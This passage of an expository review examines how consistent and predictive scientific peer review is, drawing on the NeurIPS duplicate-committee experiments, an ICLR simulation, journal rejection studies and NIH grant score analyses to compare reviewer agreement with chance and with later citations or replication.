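Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, asked whether scores vary more because papers differ or because reviewers do. They used data from H1 Connect, where invited biomedical experts recommend published papers as good, very good or exceptional and sign their reviews. The data included 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 experts, whom the study calls judges.

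In the simplest model, which is close to the score model introduced earlier, differences between papers accounted for 18 percent of the variation in ratings and differences in reviewers' leniency for 26 percent. The 18 percent is in effect an ICC of 0.18, at the bottom of the range for grants.

Ward and colleagues then used the labels that judges attach to papers, such as "technical advance" or "good for teaching", to test whether judges value different things. They condensed the labels into six factors and let each judge weight every factor differently. In this model, judges accounted for 61 percent of the variation, while papers and their journals accounted for 7 percent. When they shuffled the factors randomly among the reviews, the share explained by judges' individual weights fell from 49 percent to 0.6 percent, so the model's flexibility does not explain the pattern.

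But the 61 percent figure is probably too high. By another statistic Ward and colleagues report, the whole model, including the papers, explains only 42 percent of the variation. The two figures can conflict because the larger one adds up the variances of the judges' weights, and those variances depend on the scale of the factors. Judges also choose the labels themselves, so a judge who writes "technical advance" whenever a paper impresses her will appear to place great weight on technical advances.

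Even the 26 percent needs some caution, because judges choose which papers to recommend. A judge who recommends only the most remarkable paper of the year will give it a high rating and look lenient. When the researchers kept only papers with at least two judges, each of whom had rated at least two papers, the share for leniency fell, although judges still accounted for more of the variation in ratings than papers did. All the papers had also passed journal review and impressed at least one expert, so this was another test of ranking good work, not of filtering out bad work.

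Leniency explained much less of the disagreement at the Norwegian funders, which assign applications to reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting every reviewer's scores for habitual harshness or generosity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application.

### Co-authors on their own papers

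In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who know a piece of research intimately agree about its merits. Days after the NeurIPS 2021 submission deadline, they asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their own papers by scientific contribution, and told them that neither co-authors nor reviewers would see the answers.

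When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had guessed. Two reviewers with an ICC of 0.34 would order a random pair of papers differently a little under 40 percent of the time, if their scores follow a bell curve. Co-authors disagreed less often than that, but the difference was smaller than one would expect given how well they knew the work. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one 34 percent of the time, about as often as co-authors disagreed with each other.

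Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible, to rank papers objectively. Their data fit that view but also have less sweeping explanations. Two papers from the same group may be closer in quality than two random submissions, and each co-author may favour the paper on which they did most of the work. Authors also provided only about 36 percent of the rankings requested. Finally, the question was about contribution, and co-authors who disagree about which paper matters more might still agree that one of the papers contains a broken proof.

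### Is the disagreement intended?

Some researchers argue that low agreement is not a defect, because editors deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who thought too much agreement showed that an editor had failed to pick a diverse set of reviewers. They also quote Langfeldt, who thought low agreement might mean that a panel represents a wide range of views about what makes research valuable.

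This objection has some merit, as the earlier example of the theorist and the experimenter suggests, but it can only explain disagreement within a panel. If the editor always picks one theorist and one experimenter, a second pair chosen the same way should reach a similar combined verdict. Averages from different panels would then agree better than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, because the formula treats reviewers as interchangeable.

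The grant experiments that Boudreau reviewed show little sign of this. In them, new reviewers' average scores correlated with the original averages at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. With the Austrian ICC, the formula gives similar values for interchangeable reviewers, 0.51 for three and 0.68 for six. The comparison is rough because the funders and panels differed.

The objection also implies that reviewers with the same expertise should agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that specialists chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed roughly 15 percent more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no more than other pairs, and their scores were slightly further apart.

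So a mixture of specialists and generalists is unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. This doesn't rule out Boudreau's version of the argument, because he expects close specialists to notice different things at the frontier. Hesselberg and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but add that specialists may have received the more complex applications. Neither account easily explains why Pier's reviewers converted similar lists of strengths and weaknesses into different scores. Some weaknesses are more serious than others, but the reviewers probably also used the scale differently.

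Other kinds of evidence are needed to separate useful differences from noise. Researchers could ask reviewers to score the same paper again months later, after they had forgotten their first scores. Any change would be noise, since each reviewer's expertise would be much the same. Researchers could also compare reports point by point, to see whether the theorist and the experimenter contradict each other about the proof or care about different parts of the paper. Bornmann and colleagues found very few studies that compared the content of reviews to learn why reviewers disagree. The most direct test would compare mixed panels with uniform panels of the same size and check which better predicted whether the work held up.

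None of the studies described here does this. The judges in the H1 Connect data differ in consistent ways, but prejudice can produce consistent differences too. Hesselberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate justified from unjustified disagreement. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* comes closer, because it relates the spread of reviewers' scores to a later outcome. However, it covers only the 227 applications that were funded, out of 2,063. The funder chose them by average score, so many applications that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would have been excluded.

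## What changes when a second committee reviews the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. These experiments compare final decisions, which reflect the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's judgement, whereas most studies of agreement compare individual scores.

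### The two experiments

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, and 166 remained after four dropped out early. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Each committee reviewed the papers independently, authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted to accept. The reviewers did not know which papers had a duplicate, but the area chairs did and may have treated those papers slightly more kindly.

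By 2021, submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the conference that year, repeated the experiment on a random tenth of the 9,122 submissions. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split these people between two copies of the paper. This time, they did not tell the committees that a second copy existed. Of the duplicated papers, 882 were still under review when authors received their first reviews.

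The conference accepted a paper reviewed by both committees if either one recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a highlight of the conference, because of fatal flaws. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

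| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.330 | 0.345 |

The figures for chance disagreement come from the committees' acceptance rates. In 2021, one committee accepted 23.4 percent of the papers and the other 22.1 percent. If they had decided at random at these rates, they would have disagreed on 0.234 × 0.779 + 0.221 × 0.766, or 35.1 percent. They actually disagreed on 23.0 percent, so kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351, or 0.34. Both kappas are about twice the mean of 0.17 for individual journal reviewers. Higher agreement is expected because each committee's verdict combines several reviews.

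Two printed figures can cause confusion. Cortes and Lawrence give 43 out of 166 as 25.0 percent in their main text, but their appendix has the correct 25.9 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues report 50.6 percent for 2021, which is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected. By coincidence, 50.6 percent is also the share that the other committee accepted in 2014.

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted disagreement on 25 percent of papers and Lawrence 20 percent, while the median guess on a public forecasting site was about 30 percent. The actual figure was therefore close to what people expected. Many were still dismayed to hear that half the accepted papers would have changed, although this follows from the same data. If each committee accepts a share $a$ of papers and they disagree on a share $d$, then

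$$\text{accept precision} = 1 - \frac{d}{2a}$$

In 2014, $d$ was 0.259 and $a$ averaged 0.262, which gives 0.506.

The 2014 accept precision is uncertain because each committee accepted only about 43 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38 to 64 percent. The 2021 figure is firmer, but some authors told the organisers that they would reply in detail only for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases, authors commented only on that copy. The conference accepted just two of those 50 papers, so the one-sided replies can account for few of the 203 disagreements.

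Withdrawals affect the results more. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing both sets of reviews, and the table counts them all as agreement. Leaving them out raises disagreement to 26.6 percent and lowers kappa to about 0.31.

### Borderline papers and real disputes

Many of the 203 disputed papers could reasonably have gone either way. Area chairs had recorded whether they would mind if a paper moved up or down a category. When Beygelzimer and colleagues ignored disagreements in which a chair had marked a narrow acceptance as one that could become a rejection, or the reverse, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0 to 16.0 percent.

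That still leaves about seven in ten of the original disagreements. Ignoring near misses would also make two random committees look more consistent, so the 16.0 percent should not be compared with the 35.1 percent expected by chance. The chairs' markings contained mistakes too. Nine papers apparently ended up as rejections that could be "bumped down", because nobody updated the marking when the verdict changed.

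The organisers later showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews and asked for their opinion. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7 percent did the chair prefer the other committee's. Some disagreements came from error rather than differences of taste, because one committee had missed a serious problem that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

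The two committees also raised different points. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers into separate claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34.3 percent of reviewers' claims had a match in the other committee's reviews, and 11.9 percent had an exact equivalent. Broad judgements, such as a complaint that the method was incremental, recurred more often than specific points. A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight across the two committees, raised about 27 distinct issues, and 81 percent of these were each raised by only one reviewer.

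Differences in expertise may explain some of this, but a reviewer may also leave out a point because she overlooked it or thought it too minor. The sample consists of accepted papers, and reviewers may agree more about the flaws in hopeless ones.

For 101 of the papers, Liu and colleagues also had a language model check the reviewers' claims against the text. Claims that both committees raised held up no more often than claims that only one raised. A second reviewer making the same criticism may therefore add little reason to believe it. However, the model checked the final published versions. Authors may have been more likely to fix a problem that both committees mentioned, which would make those criticisms look wrong.

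### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and chooses a few for spotlights or talks. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for this higher tier and agreed on only three. On average, 88.8 percent of one committee's choices were not among the other's. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the chairs' markings to calculate how the results would have changed under slightly stricter or more generous standards.

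| Papers counted as accepted | Average share accepted (also the overlap expected by chance) | Actual overlap | Reduction in disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 11.2% | 8% |
| All accepted papers except posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 36.8% | 25% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 49.4% | 35% |
| All accepted papers plus rejections marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 57.3% | 35% |

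The 8 percent improvement over chance in the first row fits the published table of outcomes, in which the committees disagree on 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4 percent. The text of the same paper gives the disagreement rate as 5.8 percent. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, an earlier blog post by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports an improvement over chance of only 3 percent. Whether the improvement was 8 percent or 3 percent, the committees did little better than chance at choosing the same highlights.

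The overlap between the two committees' selections shrinks as the cutoff rises because a very high average score usually reflects some luck in the draw of reviewers, and a paper is unlikely to be as lucky twice. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the two committees' averages correlate at 0.586, as their final scores did in 2021. Papers in the first committee's top quarter average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected score with the second committee is 0.74, just above the cutoff of 0.67, so roughly half get in again. Papers in the top 3 percent average 2.27 with the first committee, but their expected score with the second is 1.33, well below the cutoff of 1.88.

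Noisy scores explain only part of the fall, because senior chairs also considered other things, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates from a published graph that the overlap at the top would have been about 25 percent if the chairs had used only average scores. The stricter cutoff alone would therefore have reduced the overlap from 49 to about 25 percent, and the chairs' choices reduced it further to 11 percent. This split is only approximate because so few papers were involved.

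Reviewers may also find importance harder to agree on than overall quality. In 2014, the reviewers gave each paper a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether it might have a major impact. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of only 0.27 between the two committees' average verdicts, compared with 0.55 for the main score. Some of the gap may come from the two-point scale, which tends to lower correlations.

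In 2021, papers that one committee chose for spotlights did no better with the other committee than papers chosen for posters. The other committee accepted 46 percent of the spotlight papers in any form, compared with 49 percent of the poster papers. When a committee chose a paper for a talk, the other always accepted it as a poster, but this happened with only six papers, too few to show much.

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that NeurIPS decisions would be more arbitrary if the conference accepted far fewer papers, but might not be appreciably less arbitrary if it accepted more. Accepting 34.4 percent of papers would have increased the overlap between the two committees' acceptances, but only by about as much as chance would predict.

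### The 2014 score model and a problem with it

Cortes and Lawrence attribute most of the inconsistency to reviewers' personal opinions. They fitted the score model introduced earlier to about 6,000 scores from 2014 and estimated variances of 1.28 for the quality that all reviewers see, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. After they adjusted for leniency, shared quality made up about half of the remaining variance (1.28 of 2.55).

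Cortes and Lawrence then used this 50:50 split to simulate a conference with three reviewers per paper and an acceptance rate of 23 percent. The simulated committees shared 61 to 63 percent of their accepted papers, depending on which of the paper's figures you use. The real committees shared about 50 percent. Cortes and Lawrence thought sampling error could explain the difference, and noted that the simulation might be too optimistic because it left out the discussion.

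They also thought the model's 0.50 consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' scores. But these figures measure different things. In the model, 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviews, whereas each committee's score was an average of at least three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages should have correlated at

$$\frac{3 \times 0.50}{1 + 2 \times 0.50} = 0.75$$

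The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so it is about three standard errors too low. Working backwards from 0.55 gives the share of shared quality in a single review:

$$\frac{0.55}{3 - 2 \times 0.55} \approx 0.29$$

This lower figure also fits the committees' decisions better. In a simulation, Arbuzov and colleagues set the variance of the noise in one review to 2.45 times the variance of quality, to match the 0.55 correlation. This again makes quality's share about 0.29. The simulated committees shared 50.5 percent of accepted papers, almost exactly as in the two experiments, although the model had not been fitted to that result.

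The 2021 correlation of 0.586 implies a share of 0.32 for a single review if each committee had three reviewers per paper, or 0.26 if it had four. The published account doesn't give the number of reviewers, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found an average of 3.9 reviews per paper in a copy of the public reviews, which suggests four. Both shares are close to those for journal and grant reviewers.

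Even with this much noise, review removes most weak papers in the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues. A paper from the bottom half has only a 5 percent chance of acceptance, while one from the top 0.5 percent has a 98 percent chance. A paper that belongs between the top 10 and top 25 percent should always get in, but does so only 51 percent of the time. These results give some support to the view that peer review is a coarse filter, although quality here means only what reviewers agree on.

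### Can discussion explain the gap?

The 2014 model may have overestimated shared quality because reviewers on the same committee moved their scores closer together after reading each other's reports. The model would treat this extra agreement as quality that every reviewer can see, although a separate committee would not share that agreement.

Huang summarises three studies of this effect. Gao and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers at a large language-processing conference tended to move towards each other's scores. At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, Kargaran and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between reviewers fell by about 9 to 10 percent after authors replied. Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a large randomised trial to test for herding, in which a group follows whoever speaks first. They found no evidence that the reviewer who opened the discussion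 had a disproportionate influence on the outcome.

Convergence of this kind doesn't change a committee's average score, so it makes reviewers on the same committee look more alike without changing the correlation between committees. But to explain the whole gap between a true share of 0.29 and an apparent share of 0.50, discussion among three reviewers would have to shrink the differences between their scores by about a quarter. A 10 percent reduction, similar to the ICLR figure, would raise the apparent share only to about 0.37.

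The 2021 data also show that discussion did not cause the disagreement between committees. Their average scores correlated at only 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews, before the discussion period, and the final correlation was 0.586, so discussion and the authors' replies barely changed how closely the committees agreed. The early scores imply a share of 0.31 for a single review with three reviewers per committee, or 0.25 with four.

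In 2014, the correlation between the two committees' scores started high, fell as organisers chased late reviews, and recovered during the discussion. Late reviews were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous. Cortes and Lawrence warn against reading much into these changes because they had so few papers. Late reviews can't easily explain the gap, since the fitted model used the same reviews.

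An area chair who recruits like-minded reviewers would also produce a committee whose members agree with each other but not with other committees. This could have happened in 2014. In 2021, the organisers divided each paper's reviewers at random, and the committees' scores correlated only slightly better than in 2014. Like-minded recruitment is therefore unlikely to be a major cause, and part of the gap between agreement within committees and agreement across them remains unexplained.

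### An estimate without a second committee

Running a second committee adds to the reviewing workload, by about 10 percent in the 2021 experiment. Huang, an independent researcher, tried to estimate the same kind of disagreement from ordinary, public ICLR records. The October 2026 preprint is exploratory because Huang wrote the analysis plan after starting to fit the models and made several important choices after seeing results.

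The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. For each year, Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers of the same paper. Differences between papers accounted for 38 to 58 percent of the variation, depending on the year. A second model used the average and spread of a paper's scores to predict whether ICLR would accept it. Huang then simulated two new committees for every paper that had received a decision. With the usual number of reviewers for each year, the two committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers.

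To test the method, Huang compared its 2021 estimate with the NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers and using the same acceptance rate. The real committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of these papers. The simulated ones disagreed on 24.0 percent with three reviewers, which is within the margin of error, but only 21.9 percent with four, which is too low. Adding randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the four-reviewer figure to 25.7 percent.

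Random decisions by chairs can't be the whole explanation, though, because they don't affect scores, and the simulated committees' average scores correlated at 0.669 with four reviewers, compared with 0.586 in the experiment. Like the 2014 model, this one used scores from reviewers who had discussed the paper together, and it seems to have overestimated agreement for the same reason. Papers at the two conferences may also have differed in how much their quality varied. The test also doesn't rule out much noisier reviewers, since the results still matched the experiment when Huang assumed them.

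Huang found no robust trend in disagreement over the nine years. With the number of reviewers held at two, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But this estimate left out withdrawn papers, which tended to have low scores and grew from none in the 2017 records to a quarter of submissions in 2025. Including them reduced the rise to 0.21 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend was also not significant when Huang used each year's actual number of reviewers, partly because ICLR moved from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021.

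With nine yearly estimates, the analysis can reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year. It could therefore have missed a modest decline in the consistency of decisions as ICLR grew from 489 submissions to 11,663. The NeurIPS experiments found no clear change between 2014 and 2021 either, but the 2014 experiment was so small that a comparison of the two could have missed a moderate change.

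## Whether review scores predict later citations and replication

The two NeurIPS committees agreed on about half of the papers they accepted. That agreement could still reflect a shared taste that has little to do with a paper's later influence or whether it is right. Studies that follow papers for several years find that review scores predict citations only weakly, and they seem to predict them least well among accepted papers. There is less evidence on replication, and most of it concerns experts who judged papers after publication.

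### The 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted to their conference, including the nine-tenths that only one committee had reviewed. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations was indistinguishable from zero (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049).

They then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by title and contact author, and found 680. Of these, 427 had appeared elsewhere, many at leading conferences, and the rest existed only as preprints or standalone PDFs. Among the 680, review scores and citations had a correlation of 0.22 (standard error 0.038). Some had received hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited had more than all but two of the accepted papers.

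Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones, which is close to the view of peer review as a coarse filter. The two correlations are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because the conference chose the accepted papers largely by the same review score that the correlations are meant to test.

### How much selection hides

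Because accepted papers have similar scores, range restriction would weaken the correlation among them even if score and citations were related in the same way across all submissions. The size of the effect depends on $u$, the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all submissions. If $r$ is the correlation among all submissions, the correlation in the selected group is

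$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If review scores have a correlation of 0.30 with a later outcome, such as citations, across all submissions, a conference that accepts the top 23 percent by score alone will see a weaker correlation among accepted papers. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, those of accepted papers have a standard deviation of 0.48, compared with 1 for all submissions. The range-restriction formula then gives a correlation of 0.145/0.965, or 0.15, which is half the original value and due to selection alone.

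The same formula applies to the rejected papers, which cover a wider range of scores. Their standard deviation is 0.74, and a correlation of 0.30 shrinks only to 0.23.

| Group | Expected if the overall correlation is 0.30 | Observed in 2014 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rejected papers that could be traced | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

A single weak relationship therefore reproduces the result for rejected papers almost exactly. For accepted papers, range restriction explains 0.15 of the 0.25 drop from 0.30 to 0.05. The remaining 0.10 is two standard errors, about the most that chance would plausibly produce.

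The observed gap between the two groups is 0.17, and range restriction alone would create a gap of 0.08. The remaining difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the data are compatible with reviewers being equally accurate at ranking good papers and poor ones. The data are also compatible with Cortes and Lawrence's preferred reading, but do not establish it.

The calculation is approximate because area chairs did not select by score alone. Accepted papers therefore have a wider range of scores than they otherwise would, which should weaken the effect. But when chairs accept low-scoring papers because they see promise in them, the low scorers among accepted papers are unusually good, which weakens the correlation in that group. The 584 rejected papers that nobody traced add to the uncertainty. Some probably never appeared anywhere, and if those had the lowest scores, the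 true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.

A correlation of 0.30 is modest. If a conference picked the top quarter of papers by score, about 38 percent of them would also be in the top quarter by citations, compared with 25 percent for a random draw. The correlation is weak partly because the scores are noisy. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, and dividing 0.30 by the square root of 0.55 gives 0.40, the correlation that citations would have with a perfectly reliable score. Even averaging the scores of an unlimited number of reviewers with the same tastes would leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

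Among accepted papers, two other scores predicted citations better than the main score did. The yes-or-no verdict on whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, since the two committees' confidence scores for the same paper correlated at 0.39. Reviewers may also feel surer about popular topics, where more researchers might cite the paper. The comparison is unfair to the main score because the conference selected papers on quality rather than confidence, which narrowed the main score's range more.

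### Manuscripts that journals turned down

Journal studies usually compare accepted papers with rejected ones that later appeared elsewhere. The best known, *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014), followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), editors rejected 722 of them without review and eventually accepted only 62. Other journals published roughly four in five of the rejected manuscripts.

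On average, manuscripts that editors rejected without review received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Papers with lower reviewer scores also tended to receive fewer citations, whether they were accepted or rejected. But the three journals rejected the 14 most cited papers in the sample.

That last finding attracted the most attention, but chance could explain it. The journals accepted 62 of the 808 papers that were eventually published, or about 8 percent. A random selection of 62 would have included about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all of them about one time in three. The result can't show that the journals did worse than chance at the very top, though it gives no sign that they did better. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) quotes the study's methods as saying that all three journals ranked among the top ten in a citation index, so the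 14 papers succeeded without the exposure that such a journal would have given them.

Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, examined reviewers' opinions separately from editors' decisions. They studied 507 submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, which accepted 128 of them, and counted each paper's citations in the three years after publication. Papers that were never published counted as zero. Relative to an average of 1, citations were 1.56 for accepted papers, 0.87 for those rejected after review, and 0.60 for those rejected without review.

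Reviewers' ratings predicted citations poorly. Jackson and colleagues measured this by the area under a curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen paper with above-average citations had a better rating than a randomly chosen paper with fewer. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The reviewers' average rating scored 0.59. Of the six qualities they rated, clarity of writing was most strongly linked to citations, which fits Cortes and Lawrence's guess about confidence.

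Of the papers the editors accepted, 57 percent drew more citations than average, against 24 percent of those they rejected. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.30. Their decisions matched later citations in 71 percent of cases (the abstract gives 68), but this figure makes them look better than they were. Only 165 of the 507 submissions drew more citations than average, so an editor who rejected everything would have been right 67 percent of the time.

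Decisions were correct for 69 percent of papers with three reviewers but only 35 percent of papers with two, which Jackson and colleagues take as evidence that more reviewers help. However, a third reviewer is unlikely to double the accuracy of a journal whose reviewers barely agree. The number of reviewers was not randomly assigned, so the two groups of papers may have differed from the start.

The gap was larger at one specialist journal. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* traced papers rejected by the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Those published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles. More than half of the rejected manuscripts had gone to journals with a higher impact factor, where a typical article receives more citations. Only 38 percent of these were cited more than the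 articles the original journal published in the same year.

### Acceptance brings citations of its own

In all these comparisons, acceptance can itself attract citations. Accepted papers also come out sooner: at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, rejected papers that were published elsewhere appeared almost nine months later than accepted ones. Counting citations from each paper's own publication date, as Jackson and colleagues did, corrects for the delay but not for the greater visibility of accepted papers. Accepted papers could therefore be cited more even if the journal had chosen them at random.

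This is why Cortes and Lawrence analysed accepted and rejected papers separately. When they plotted all the papers together, the link between scores and citations looked strong, but they did not trust it because being accepted by the conference had itself raised the accepted papers' citations. Separating the groups removes most of that effect but introduces range restriction, because each group covers a narrower range of scores. A study that uses only papers and their citations usually has one of these two problems.

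In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched anonymised submissions at four leading economics journals to later citations. They found that referees' recommendations strongly predict citations and that editors follow them closely. Their simplest model assumes that editors accept the papers they expect to be best and that citations measure quality without bias. They then allow for the possibility that journals set different standards for different papers, that citations systematically misstate quality, and that publication itself adds citations.

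The "strong" relationship contrasts with the results from NeurIPS and the medical journals. One reason may be that the economists studied submissions rather than accepted papers, so the referees' recommendations covered the full range of quality. The second finding complicates the first. If editors nearly always publish the papers that referees like, few well-reviewed papers go unpublished, and it is hard to tell how many citations came from a paper's merit and how many from the journal without relying on a statistical model.

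*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* accounts for journal prestige more simply, by comparing a rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. Rejected manuscripts received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. Journal prestige can't easily explain that gap, so this is some of the better evidence that rejection is informative. It doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed, since editors reject many manuscripts on their own. Some papers may also have been cited less because their new journal's readers were less interested in the subject.

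The NeurIPS experiments also allow a comparison within a single venue. In 2021, the conference published almost all of the 203 papers that only one committee recommended, along with the 99 that both recommended. If the 99 have since drawn clearly more citations, a second committee's approval helps predict citations among published papers. The comparison would cover a narrow range of papers, but conference prestige could not explain the difference.

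### Grant scores at the NIH

Funding distorts the comparison even more for grants, because an unfunded project may never happen. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) therefore looked only at funded projects. For 137,215 of NIH's standard project grants, awarded from 1980 to 2008, they counted the papers that acknowledged each grant and the citations to those papers. NIH gives each application a percentile rank among those the same panel reviewed, with lower numbers for better applications.

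Grants with a percentile score one standard deviation worse, about ten points, had 18.6 percent fewer citations. Part of this difference might arise because reviewers favor famous applicants, who would be cited anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, training, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. The difference fell only to 14.8 percent. The worse-scored grants also produced 19 percent fewer papers in the most cited 1 percent, and 14 percent fewer patents that built on the research. Li and Agha infer that panels see something in a proposal that isn't in the applicant's CV.

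*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. The analysis kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, percentiles explained 0.78 percent of the variation in citations. The AUC for telling more cited grants from less cited ones was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

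The two analyses disagree less than their titles suggest, because both find a real difference in average outcomes that is much smaller than the variation between grants. The average grant in the full dataset led to 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to far more citations than the rest. A drop of 18.6 percent is about 54 citations, or 0.09 standard deviations. Squaring 0.09 gives a little under 1 percent, close to the figure that Fang and colleagues report.

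An applicant whose grant misses the cutoff by two points has good reason to think that luck decided it, but a funder who chooses thousands of projects cares about the average, and small differences add up. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the top 20 percent of applications and let NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its programme priorities. On their fitted line, each one-point improvement in percentile corresponds to 9.6 more citations. Funding the better-scoring half of the top 20 percent instead of drawing lots would improve the average percentile by roughly 4 or 5 points, and so bring perhaps 45 more citations per grant, or about 15 percent.

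That gain probably overstates what reviewers contribute. Fang and colleagues did not adjust for the year of the award, and both citation rates and competition for grants rose over the period, so later grants tended to have better percentiles and more citations. NIH may also cut the budget of a project it funds despite a poor score. In at least one set of NIH grants, better-ranked projects received more money, and rank did not predict the number of highly cited papers per million dollars.

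Neither analysis provides much evidence about poor applications, because only about 1 percent of the funded grants had a percentile worse than 50. Fang and colleagues accept that review can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, and that percentiles have some predictive power over a wider range. But evidence that NIH panels recognise bad proposals has to come from something other than the results of funded projects.

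### Which findings hold up

Citations measure attention, which false results can also attract. The largest recent test of whether published findings are true comes from SCORE, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find quick ways of judging how far to trust a paper. As The New York Times (2026) reported in April, 865 researchers examined 3,900 social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. They tried to replicate 164 of the studies, some with new volunteers and some with other data, and about half gave the same result as the original.

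Since these papers were published, nearly all of them will have passed peer review. A reader who knew only that a social-science finding had been published should therefore have put its chance of replicating at about 50%. We can't tell from this figure whether review helped, because nobody in the project replicated rejected manuscripts. If only a third of those would have replicated, reviewers were screening out false claims much better than chance, but if half would have, they were doing no better than chance.

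SCORE also asked experts to predict the outcomes of 132 replications, and they were right about three-quarters of the time. Outcomes were split roughly evenly, so guessing would be right half the time. The experts' accuracy therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, well above the agreement between two journal reviewers of the same manuscript. If the figure pools the forecasts of several experts, a single reviewer would do worse. Still, published papers evidently contain clues to their reliability, and specialists can detect many of them when asked.

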